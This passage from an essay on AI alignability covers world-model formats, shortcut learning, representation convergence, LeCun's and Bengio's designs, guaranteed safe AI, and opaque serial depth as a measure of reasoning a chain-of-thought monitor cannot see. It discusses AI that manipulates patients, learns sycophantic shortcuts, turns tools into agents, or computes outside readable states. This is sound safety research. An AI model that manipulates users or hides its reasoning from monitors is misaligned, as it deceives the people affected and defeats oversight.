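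Byrnes replied that the project is hopelessly impractical if programmers have to type in facts such as "tyres are black". If a learning algorithm instead picks up these facts from data, Byrnes argued, the world-model will fill up with statements like "entity 92852384 implies entity 8593483 with probability 0.36", and the AI's goals will refer to entities that nobody can identify. Mayer thought even this would be a lot of progress compared with neural networks. Mayer also thought that people who understood the algorithm well could force its world-models into particular shapes, some of which might correspond to properties that matter for alignment.

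Byrnes did not find this plausible. He thought that studying whether an AI stores its knowledge as connections in a graph or in some component of a transformer would not teach anyone how to make it advise people rather than manipulate them. For example, an AI that advises a patient about an operation has to predict what the patient will understand and which facts might change their mind. It would need much the same predictions to manipulate the patient. An adviser and a manipulator could therefore have identical world-models, in identical formats, and differ only in whether they aim to help the patient understand the choice or to get the form signed.

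Byrnes also suggested that readers could check his claim without building anything, by assuming that the world-model is a probabilistic network like the one with the sprinkler and thinking for as long as they like about what this implies for alignment. He guessed that it implies "very little".

One of Mayer's answers was that code can be much clearer than a network that does the same job. Neural networks have learned to do modular arithmetic (in which four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock) by a roundabout method involving Fourier transforms, while the obvious program is easy to read. Byrnes objected that this program has no unlabelled parameters, and that no system capable of general real-world tasks could do without them. He thought a fairer comparison was between an image classifier with 100 million weights and one with 5 million lines of code and a million meaningless variable names.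 In that case, he thought, the code would be only somewhat less inscrutable than the weights.

Mayer also proposed that if we knew how a system stores concepts, we could work out the fewest it needs for a task and withhold the rest. For many tasks, this might leave the AI unable to think about manipulating people. Byrnes replied that manipulating people is useful for many tasks. For example, an AI designing a better solar cell could manipulate people to get more resources for experiments. An algorithm that can learn about cars by looking at a street can also learn about humans. Removing the concept of a human would require finding it in the world-model, which brings back the problem of interpretability.

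Another suggestion was to limit how many steps ahead the AI searches, which is easy in a program with a visible loop. Byrnes agreed that people can always make an AI dumber, but nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan takes, and it might take fewer than the intended one. Mayer mentioned that it is easier to prove things about code than about neural networks. Byrnes doubted that anyone could prove much about what an AI would do in the real world, since the proof would not include the real world.

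Other participants agreed with Mayer about the value of understanding. One doubted that anyone could keep a changing system aligned without a good model of how it would change, and expected any formal definition of alignment to depend on a formal theory of intelligence. Another argued that knowing how to build a planner that accepts any goal would solve the problem of training producing the wrong goal. The reply was that such a planner would be an advance, but its goals might still generalise badly to new situations or shift as it kept learning.

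Byrnes's argument about goals is stronger than Mayer's, because Mayer never gave an example of a storage format that favours advice over manipulation. But structure can still affect how easily people can check a system. For example, a monitor may catch a plan to frighten the patient into agreeing only if the AI has to write out its reasoning. Byrnes's claim is about the format of the world-model, so it doesn't count against this effect.

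Byrnes does think some designs are more alignable than others. He accepted that a more readable world-model would be a minor reason to prefer Mayer's approach, and added that language models may also have safety advantages, since they rely on human concepts and write out chains of thought. His work on the brain also emphasizes its overall design. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his division of the brain into a learning subsystem, which models the world and makes plans, and a separate steering subsystem. On this view, a developer comparing the alignability of two designs should look at how each one steers what it has learned, and could mostly ignore how it stores it.

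### Training data and the pull of simple solutions

*You Are What You Eat* argues that a model's internal structure comes largely from patterns in its training data. Models with the same architecture can fit the same data but differ on new inputs, so a developer can't tell from the architecture which of these models training will produce.

Better data might seem to be the answer. Developers could describe the behaviour they want so thoroughly that only an aligned model would fit the data best. The paper argues that training could still produce something else, because a simpler model that makes slightly more errors can win. The reasoning comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to explain how models such as neural networks generalise. Most of its results concern Bayesian learning, which assigns probabilities to all possible settings of the weights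 and updates them as data arrives. Each region of similar settings has a score and, leaving out smaller terms,

score = examples × average error + complexity × log(examples).

The region with the lower score is more probable. Complexity here means the local learning coefficient, which is lower when a solution still works after many small changes to its weights.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aligned solution has an average error 0.01 lower than a misaligned shortcut, but a complexity 10 higher. After 5,000 examples, the aligned solution gains 5,000 × 0.01 = 50 from its accuracy and loses 10 × log(5,000), about 85, from its complexity, so the shortcut is more probable. After 20,000 examples, the aligned solution gains 200 and loses about 99, so it is more probable. The two are equally probable when examples ÷ log(examples) equals 10 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000, at about 9,100 examples. With enough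 data, developers get the solution they trained for, but they can't say how much is enough without knowing the differences in error and complexity.

According to the paper, shortcuts are likely because human values involve so many rules and exceptions. A model might need far less machinery to follow a rough rule that fits most of the training examples, such as agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe, than to learn all of these. Compressing a model to run on a phone may make shortcuts more likely, since compression usually sacrifices some accuracy for simplicity.

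Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, so the formula may not describe real training, but there is some evidence that it is a useful guide. Carroll and colleagues (2025), whose work the paper describes, trained transformers on a simple statistical task and found that the models first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex, more accurate one. In this case, however, a preference for simplicity would have helped, because the simple solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised its training examples.

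Architecture still affects the formula, because the theory measures complexity in the space of possible weights, which the architecture defines. A rule that is simple for one architecture to represent may be complicated for another. If a different architecture reduced the complexity gap in the example from 10 to 5, the aligned solution would overtake the shortcut after about 4,200 examples instead of 9,100, which would be a real difference in alignability. But complexity also depends on the data, so nobody could calculate this difference from the two architectures alone. The paper lists architecture, along with the data and the optimisation method, among the things engineers adjust to get the model they want.

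### Whether capable models converge

The paper also mentions that larger models could be easier to interpret because they may converge on simpler structures that they all share. This idea comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality, and that the similarity extends across architectures. If this is right, the choice between neural architectures will matter less as models improve, at least to people trying to identify the concepts inside them.

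Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and data. The models that did well on many tasks represented images in similar ways, while the weaker models varied more. Researchers in this field call such similarity "alignment", but it has nothing to do with goals. Huh and colleagues suggest that the more tasks a model has to do, the fewer ways there are to succeed at all of them, and that a larger model is more likely to reach the best solution whatever its architecture. They also expect larger networks to tend more strongly toward simple solutions, which would narrow the possibilities further.

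Huh and colleagues then compared language models with vision models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture-caption pair, they listed the other captions closest to it in the language model's internal representations and the other pictures closest to it in the vision model's, then measured the share of pairs that appeared on both lists. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the average share reached only 0.16, or fewer than two of the ten neighbours on each list. This is well above the 0.01 expected by chance, and they left open whether it indicates strong agreement.

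Four papers in 2026 disputed what this evidence shows. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that large models can look similar by accident. Some measures of similarity rise when models use longer lists of numbers to represent each input, and deeper models give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity above the level this typically produced. The correction lowered the correlation between one measure of overall similarity and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly place the same things close together, but found little evidence that their overall arrangements match.

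Even the agreement about neighbours may be crude. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024, and the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many items available, a vision model might match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches the car's caption to one about the same model of car. Agreement between models trained on the same kind of data, however, persisted as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues also found that, among the most recent language models, better models no longer agreed more with vision models.

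*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found broader agreement between models by linking all the items in each model into a tree with the shortest possible total length. The trees of more capable models increasingly shared the same links, but the distances between items matched much less.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these results conflict partly because the tests demand different degrees of agreement. Choosing ten neighbours from a larger collection requires the models to agree on finer distinctions, which explains at least part of the fall Koepke and colleagues found. About 88% of the links that two models' trees share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so comparing trees adds little to counting shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues' correction can also remove a trend when applied to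 the best match among many layers. In one family of language models, it turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared models at a fixed layer instead, the trend kept its original direction. They conclude that whether models converge on a whole arrangement is still an open question.

Most of this dispute is about whether pictures and text lead to the same representations, and it reveals little about architecture. For example, the language models that Gröger and colleagues tested were all transformers. The 78 vision models are better evidence, but they differed in training as well as architecture. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that models may be alike partly because researchers share preferences and use hardware that suits some designs better than others. An unusual architecture might not fit the pattern.

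Convergence would not solve Wentworth's problem with labels either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that finding similar structures in two models isn't enough to show what the structures represent. If most photographs of huskies contain snow, two vision models might both learn a feature that responds to huskies and to snow. A researcher who labelled the feature "husky" would be wrong about both models, even if their features matched exactly.

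Of these arguments, the convergence hypothesis comes closest to implying that neural designs are equally alignable, since capable models with the same concepts might be about equally easy to interpret. But two systems can share concepts and have different goals, as the adviser and the manipulator do. They can also differ in how easy they are to monitor, since a looped transformer could share every concept with a standard one and still write out less of its reasoning.

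## Designs proposed as safe by construction

Two models can share every concept and still have different goals, so a developer who wants to know what a finished model will do has to check that model. Computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out, shows that no program can correctly report, for every possible AI, whether it is aligned. With such a program, developers could build whatever performed best, discard the misaligned results, and worry much less about architecture.

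### Why no checker works for every program

Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. "Never produces a harmful output" qualifies, if someone has defined "harmful" exactly. By the theorem, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. To see why, suppose that someone has written a perfect checker. An adversary can defeat it in three steps:

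1. The adversary writes a program that contains a copy of the checker and can reproduce its own code, which is a standard programming trick.
2. When the program runs, it applies the checker to its own code.
3. If the verdict is "aligned", the program produces a harmful output. If the verdict is "misaligned", it produces only harmless ones.

The checker is wrong either way, so it is not perfect. The argument doesn't show that any particular AI is impossible to check. A checker could be right about many programs and return "don't know" for the rest.

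*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) concludes that developers should stop trying to align arbitrary programs. They should instead start from a few components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which yields an unlimited number of systems with that property. The paper focuses on halting, the property of always finishing. A neural network without loops performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it always halts, and so does any finite stack of such networks.

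If a network always halts and its input has a fixed length, someone could in principle run it on every possible input and judge every output. This is infeasible in practice, because even an input of 300 bits, less than 40 characters of ordinary text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the outputs with a second program, the judge, which examines each one as the network produces it and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The filtered system then satisfies the judge by construction, but it runs more slowly and loses some accuracy whenever the judge replaces an output. Melo and colleagues also assume that someone has already written the judge.

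Loops bring the difficulty back. A language model that stops after a fixed number of tokens always halts, but an agent that calls the model again and again may not, and a judge that approves single outputs has not approved the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent to stop. They also propose a penalty for time, so that the agent maximises

reward − α × e^(βt),

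where t is the running time and α and β are constants. If the largest possible reward is 100, α is 1 and β is 0.1 per minute, then after about 46 minutes no reward is worth the penalty. But the formula stops only an agent that really does maximise it, and whether a trained system pursues the objective it was given is part of what needed checking. The counter is safer, because it works whatever the agent is after. It is also restrictive: an agent that manages a power grid would need restarting, and a program that restarts it automatically is another loop.

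Halting is one of the few properties that people can determine from a design without knowing how capable it is. It doesn't help much in choosing between designs, though, because a standard transformer with a limit on its output already halts, and so does a looped transformer with a limit on its loops. Melo and colleagues also acknowledge that halting makes alignment possible to check in principle but doesn't guarantee it, and that the same filtering method could produce a provably misaligned system.

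### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, wants safety to come from the way an AI chooses its actions. In slides from a talk, LeCun (2023) divides the AI into modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, an actor proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts their results. A cost module scores the prediction on a task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, and on guardrail objectives, which are safety terms that nothing can alter. The actor searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. Two other modules store recent events and configure the system for each task. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in its inputs would alter the cost.

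The guardrails inside the search are supposed to make this design alignable. The system would score every plan against them before acting, whereas fine-tuning a language model changes its tendencies and leaves people hoping that they carry over to new situations. LeCun (2024) describes the aim as systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Crest Africa reported that in 2025 he named submission to humans and empathy as the two directives he would build in.

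Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot is carrying a pan of boiling water to the sink. The short route passes a small child and has a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 10. The long route has a task cost of 5 and a guardrail cost of 0. The robot takes the long route because its total cost is 5, compared with 12 for the short one. But if the world model fails to predict that the child will step forward, the short route's guardrail cost drops to 0 and the robot takes it. If the guardrail penalises only collisions, the robot may avoid hitting the child but still splash them.

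*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* places the main difficulty in the intrinsic cost, the built-in part of the cost module. It accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone first solves a hard technical problem in that component. Collisions are easy to penalise, but empathy is hard to build in because someone would have to write a formula that picks out human suffering among the unlabelled numbers of a learned world model. The architecture usefully provides a place for the right objective, but no one has yet worked out how to write that objective.

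LeCun also argues for the design on grounds of capability. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he told an audience in July 2026 that large language models are a dead end. In Shaastra's interview *The future of AI is not LLMs*, he complains that AI was once all about search and is now just computation with a fixed number of layers, but a model that writes a chain of thought can run its layers many times. His company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to build world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from his own circle in May found current world models still brittle. In September, Begeek's *World models* (2026) described the leading companies in the field as silent about their products. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how capable a complete system would be, or whether its guardrails would work.

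### Bengio's Scientist AI

LeCun's system pursues goals and relies on people to choose them well. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, proposes an AI with no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. Their Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no preferences and would only estimate probabilities.

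*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build such a predictor. Developers first rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. If someone wrote "AI will never surpass humans", the data records that this person said so, and leaves the truth of the sentence for the AI to estimate. A neural network, the Predictor, then learns to estimate the probability that any statement is true, given all the data. On hard questions, a second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements, much like the steps of a proof, and the Predictor evaluates each of them. Ordinary code controls how the answers are used, and can withhold an answer or block an action if the Predictor's estimate of harm is too high.

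*AI Safety* (2026) uses the example of an AI agent that proposes installing a software patch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two theories explain the evidence about the patch equally well. One puts the chance of serious harm at 19.9%, and the other puts it at 0.1%, the same as without the patch. Ordinary training may produce a network that settles on the second theory. The Predictor should average the two and report 10%. Installing the patch would then raise the odds of harm from 1:999 to 1:9, a factor of 111. The code blocks the patch if the natural logarithm of this factor, about 4.7, exceeds a limit that people have set.

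Training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. It learns only to explain a fixed set of data, whereas a chatbot trained on approval can learn to please. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Their reasoning is that a disaster would take many coordinated mistakes, and nothing in training pushes towards them. If a disaster took 50 underestimates of harm, each with an independent 1-in-10 chance, its probability would be 1 in 10⁵⁰. It would be far more likely if a single flaw, such as treating anything described as maintenance as harmless, could cause all 50. The proof depends on such flaws being rare, which the paper supports with theoretical arguments.

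The proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. There is no algorithm yet for separating facts from claims, only a list of requirements that one would have to meet. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a reason for caution about this separation. It argues that rewarding true answers in training may still produce an agent that is dishonest in new situations, meaning that it doesn't give the answer it considers most probable. Bengio would reply that the Predictor isn't an agent and so has no reason to lie, but the training has to ensure that this is true.

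Scientist AI's safety is supposed to come mostly from its data and training, not its architecture. The Predictor could be an ordinary transformer. The proposed architectural safeguard is to have a predictor without memory answer questions while separate, human-readable code takes all the actions.

LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The first will be a guardrail to monitor other companies' agents. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the necessary methods only on narrow subjects, with networks much smaller than the leading ones. They hope that an AI that learns how the world works will need less data than one that learns to answer questions directly. Their example is Go, whose rules fit on a page, although playing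 it well takes a large network. But they concede that this approach has mostly done worse when the AI has to learn the rules itself.

The safety case for Scientist AI depends partly on its capability, because Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it guards. A Scientist AI less capable than the agent might be perfectly honest and still miss a plan too clever for it to detect. They also expect more computing power to make Scientist AI both more accurate and safer, whereas the usual worry is that more computing power makes an AI less safe. If they are right, an assessment of its alignability would have to state how much computing power it had.

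### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for moving from testing AI systems to calculating how safe they are. Bridge engineering went through a similar change. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4%. Bengio co-wrote the paper, and Scientist AI fits within its framework.

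A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI. A world model describes mathematically what each output would do to the world, and a specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then tries to prove that the AI's output meets the specification, and the system releases only the outputs that pass. For a machine that makes DNA, the world model would relate molecules to disease, the specification would forbid anything that could help make a pathogen, and the verifier would have to prove that the risk from each requested sequence was below a set limit.

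Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part. The lowest grade for the verifier is having none, and higher grades include informal tests, automated attacks and, at the top, a proof short enough for people to read. They count only the top three of the eleven verifier grades as strong guarantees. World models range from black-box simulators to models proved consistent with the laws of physics.

The AI at the centre of such a system can be anything, including a network that nobody understands. This is closer to Christiano's plan of using whatever works than to MIRI's search for new foundations. People would need to understand the world model rather than the network, which may be easier, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. A developer who compared two networks for alignability would learn little about such a system, because its safety depends on the parts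 around the network.

A proof about a world model applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 0.999ⁿ after n steps, which is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. They add that an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans must have an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because the AI's picture could be in a form that no person or verifier can use.

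In 2024 the working examples were narrow. Engineers had written world models by hand for aircraft controllers, and researchers had translated some simple programs from one language to another with proof that the translation did the same thing. The paper's other examples included household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate, but nobody has a precise specification for "ensuring no harm comes to humans" when a robot works in an unfamiliar home. More powerful theorem provers make the verifier easier to build, but they can't establish whether the specification is right.

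### Getting the objective wrong

All these designs require someone to specify what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler stand-in, such as a list of forbidden subjects, may work until an AI searches for plans that satisfy it, because the search can find plans that exploit the stand-in's flaws, as in Christiano's translation example.

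One approach is to stay with narrow tasks, where a specification can be short. Another is to use AI to find cases on which two proposed specifications disagree, so that people can choose between them. Bengio and colleagues propose a system that avoids this choice by considering every plausible reading of an instruction and rejecting any action that would be dangerous under some of those readings. This should prevent some disasters, but it will also block a good deal of harmless work, and nobody will know how much until the system is tried on real requests.

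### Turning a predictor into an agent

A safe predictor is also easy to misuse. In the case Bengio and colleagues describe, a user asks what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, a simple program carries out the answer, and the user feeds in the results and asks again. The loop as a whole then pursues a goal, even though the predictor has none. *Tools want to become agents* adds that this could happen without any bad intent. A request for the best plan is a request for the best use of all available resources, and the most useful resource may be the tool itself, running as an agent.

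Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of the predictor as a guardrail that checks each question and answer for danger. Whoever holds the weights can remove this guardrail, so Bengio and colleagues also call for security, laws and treaties. Their 2026 proof concerns goals that arise inside the predictor and doesn't rule out its use in an agent. An assessment of the predictor's alignability would therefore not carry over to the products people build from it, which is the problem Wei Dai raised about combining research programmes.

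### Why agents may win anyway

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks few people would use tool AIs, the safer kind. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* defines a tool AI as one that works out the best action and shows it to a person, while an agent AI also carries it out. People would rather be taken to their destination than given good directions. Waiting for a person also limits speed. If human approval takes half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the pace. In chess, teams of people and computers once beat computers alone, but as the programs improved, the human partners increasingly contributed mistakes.

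Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem. It can always refrain from acting, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool on any task. One answer is that a language model gets most of its ability from learning to predict a fixed body of text, which is tool-like training, and that the agent built on top adds comparatively little. Bengio and colleagues say that a predictor can also help design experiments by estimating what each would reveal. Neither answer removes the economic pressure to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, observes that companies make their AIs into agents because customers want them.

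Gwern's argument applies most to Scientist AI, because LeCun's system is already an agent and a guaranteed safe system can be one if its verifier is fast enough. This may be why LawZero is starting with a guardrail, which companies could add to the agents they already sell. The argument is about performance and demand, so even if it is right, tools could still be easier to align. Their lower usefulness would then be an alignment tax. But Gwern also doubts that tools are safe, since people who come to trust a tool stop checking its answers.

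### What a design can show before anyone builds it

A proof about an unbuilt design identifies the assumptions people would be trusting, so critics can challenge them before anyone pays for a training run. Critics of LeCun's design, for example, could focus on its cost module. An argument on paper can also establish some limits on capability, such as how much an AI can speed up with a human in the loop. It can't establish the size of the alignment tax. MIRI's alternative also looked more alignable on paper, but it was abandoned.

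LawZero could build a modest prototype by training two identical transformers to predict equally well, one on ordinary text and one on text that separates facts from claims, and comparing how often each tells users what they want to hear. Because capability would be matched, a clear difference would be the first real evidence for the method. However, it would be evidence about training data, since both models would have the same architecture. To test the architecture, LawZero would have to keep the Predictor fixed, run it with and without the surrounding code, and count both the harmful actions the code stopped and the useful ones it blocked.

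## Measures computed from an architecture before training

Opaque serial depth measures how much computation a system can do in sequence without producing readable intermediate steps. It is the best-developed attempt to give developers a number for an unbuilt design that they can consider alongside its expected benchmark scores. Arguments about the design can expose its assumptions but don't provide such a number. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind defined the measure in March 2026 in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They started from Korbak and colleagues' argument that a transformer has to write out any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps. Measuring depth makes "sufficiently long" more precise and extends the argument to other architectures.

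### How to count the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, rather than the number of layers, because it isn't clear what counts as a layer. An engineer could treat a rescaling step as its own layer or as part of the next one, and an attention layer does far more work in sequence than a single multiplication. A circuit here is a diagram of a calculation, made of small operations called gates. A gate can combine two numbers, for instance by adding them or taking the larger, or apply a simple function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

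Gates that don't need each other's results can work at the same time, so depth counts only the steps that have to happen in order. Someone who adds eight numbers one by one needs seven steps. Someone who adds them in four pairs, then adds the four results in two pairs, and then adds the last two numbers needs only three. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. Since the same function can have deep and shallow circuits, the definition uses the shallowest:

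depth of a network = smallest depth of any circuit of permitted size that computes the same function

The limit on size rules out lookup tables. A circuit could store the right output for every possible input, and looking up an answer takes only about as many steps as the input has bits. Without the limit, a system that reasoned for a million steps about a 300-bit question would have a depth of around 300, even though the table would be far too large to build. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore allow only circuits whose size is polynomial in the network's number of weights, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of that number, such as its cube. Lookup tables grow exponentially, which exceeds this limit. They concede that other unrealistic shortcuts might meet it, and suggest that experts exclude those case by case.

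A language model runs once for every token it writes, and each run reads the tokens from earlier runs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore join all the runs into one large circuit and mark the nodes that people can read. These always include the prompt and the answer, and usually the chain of thought. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of computation between marked nodes.

Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on its depth, and a network's code describes one. The algorithm traces back from a readable point through everything that fed into it, stopping each path when it reaches another readable point. It adds up the steps along each path and keeps the largest total.

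The paper's example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies the function max(x, 0). This takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights, all at once (1 step), adds the results in pairs (2 steps) and applies max(x, 0) (1 step). This takes 4 steps.
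- The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1 step) and adds the results (2 steps). This takes 3 steps.

The bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling both hidden layers to eight units would raise it only to 11, because each sum would take one more step. Adding a third hidden layer of four units would raise it to 13. Suppose the network ran ten times, with each output becoming the next input. The opaque serial depth would still be at most 9 if people could read every output, but the bound would be 90 if they could read only the last.

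### The bounds for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues made the same calculation for Gemma 3, a family of Google models whose names give the number of weights in billions. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers. In 22 of them, each token can look back over only 512 tokens, and each of these layers takes 169 steps. The other four look back over the whole text and take 151 + 2 log₂ T steps each, where T is the number of tokens, because attention twice adds up T numbers. Reading in a token and scoring the possible next ones take another 48 steps. The total is

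22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2 log₂ T) + 48 = 4,370 + 8 log₂ T,

which comes to 4,490 at the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, because much of the extra size is width. The last column comes from a program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released. The program takes seconds, while a hand calculation can take hours, but its bounds are about 28% higher because it follows the code literally. For example, it may count adding a constant to a sum as an extra step, when the constant could have been another term in the sum. The program needs a model's code but not its trained weights, so developers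 can use it on an untrained design.

The researchers ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks and sends each token to only a few of them. Their model used 11 billion of its 91 billion weights for any one token, and the program computed a depth of 4,096 for it, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are likely to have lower depth than ordinary ones. But their model had only 28 layers, against Gemma's 48. Gemma's figure would be about 6,600 if scaled down to 28 layers, so the number of layers accounts for most of the gap. The researchers also matched the models by the number of weights in use rather than by capability, which can't be measured in an untrained model.

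In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) later got the opposite result. They ran the program on Gemma 4 and calculated a depth of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion weights and 13,750 for an ordinary model with 31 billion. They traced the higher figure to a step that sorts the tokens by expert to save time and then restores their order. The program counts this sorting even though it doesn't contribute to the model's reasoning. Neither result shows whether using experts reduces depth.

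### How depth grows in different architectures

For large models, the differences between architectures are much bigger than these errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how depth grows with the number of layers L, the number of tokens T, the width D (how many numbers the model holds for each token) and the number of latent reasoning steps C. The formulas leave out constant factors:

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows like |
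|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous latent reasoning | C × L × (log T + log D) |
| Persistent unreadable memory | no limit in terms of L, T and D |

In a standard transformer, a chain of computation can pass through the layers only once before it produces a readable token. Each layer sums numbers across the model's width, D, and the length of the text, T. Because the numbers are added in pairs, the number of sequential steps in each layer grows only logarithmically with D and T.

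A recurrent network carries a hidden state from each token to the next. An unread path can therefore go up through the L layers and along the T tokens of the text, making as many as L + T moves. Each move includes a sum across the network's width.

With continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final internal activations back in as its next input instead of choosing a token. If people can't read those activations, each latent step adds a full pass through the layers to the depth of computation they can't read. A system with unreadable memory can extend that computation across conversations by storing an intermediate result at the end of one and continuing from it in the next. Its depth is unlimited unless someone limits how often it can use the memory.

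Suppose a hypothetical model with 50 layers and a width of 4,096 processes a text of 100,000 tokens. With logarithms rounded up, the formulas give 50 × (17 + 12) = 1,450 for a transformer, about 1.2 million for a recurrent network, and 14.5 million for a model that takes 10,000 latent steps. Doubling the length of the text raises the transformer's figure by only 3% but almost doubles the recurrent network's.

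The recurrent formula overstates the depth of some designs. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of Mamba, a language model that usually carries a hidden state from token to token. An equivalent method calculates the same outputs in parallel, much as a running total of 1,000 numbers can be computed by adding them in pairs. Mamba's depth is therefore only moderately greater than a transformer's, even when it runs one token at a time.

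Whether a looped transformer is shallow or deep depends on more than its number of loops. Repeating all the layers k times for each token multiplies the depth by k, so two loops through 60 layers are about as deep as a single pass through 120. But some looped designs let the early loops on one token read what the later loops stored for previous tokens. An unread path can then run from token to token through the whole text, and Sheffield and colleagues say that the depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

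### Deciding what counts as readable

All these results depend on which states people count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no precise technical definition exists. They suggest testing a state's readability by checking whether an observer can use it alone to answer questions about the model's reasoning, such as whether someone added a hint to the prompt. A stronger version of the test searches for questions that the observer can't answer.

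The other way is to consider what training shaped the state to do. A chain of thought is probably readable if the model learned to write by imitating people, since the words should keep roughly their usual meanings. Rewarding correct answers weakens this argument, because it favours any text that helps the model reach them, whether or not people can follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the chains of thought of current reasoning models are likely still readable, but that much more of this training could change that. When the training leaves doubt, researchers can reword the state without changing its meaning to people and see whether the model does worse. If it does, it may have been relying on something people can't see, though the unfamiliar wording could also explain the drop.

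Judgments about which states are readable can change the computed depth by a large factor. Engels and colleagues calculated that DiffusionGemma, which revises a block of text over many steps, has either 28.6 times or 1.1 times the depth of the comparable standard model, depending on whether the states between steps count as readable. Some other models feed back a blend of several possible tokens instead of a single one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the blends as readable because they consist of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because pretraining did not include such blends. For a model that takes 1,000 such steps, the two depths differ by a factor of about 1,000.

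People may also be unable to follow the reasoning even when they can read the states. If a diffusion model's draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7", people can see that its guess changed but not why. A chain of thought often gives the reasons too, but opaque serial depth does not distinguish between the two cases.

### NLS depth

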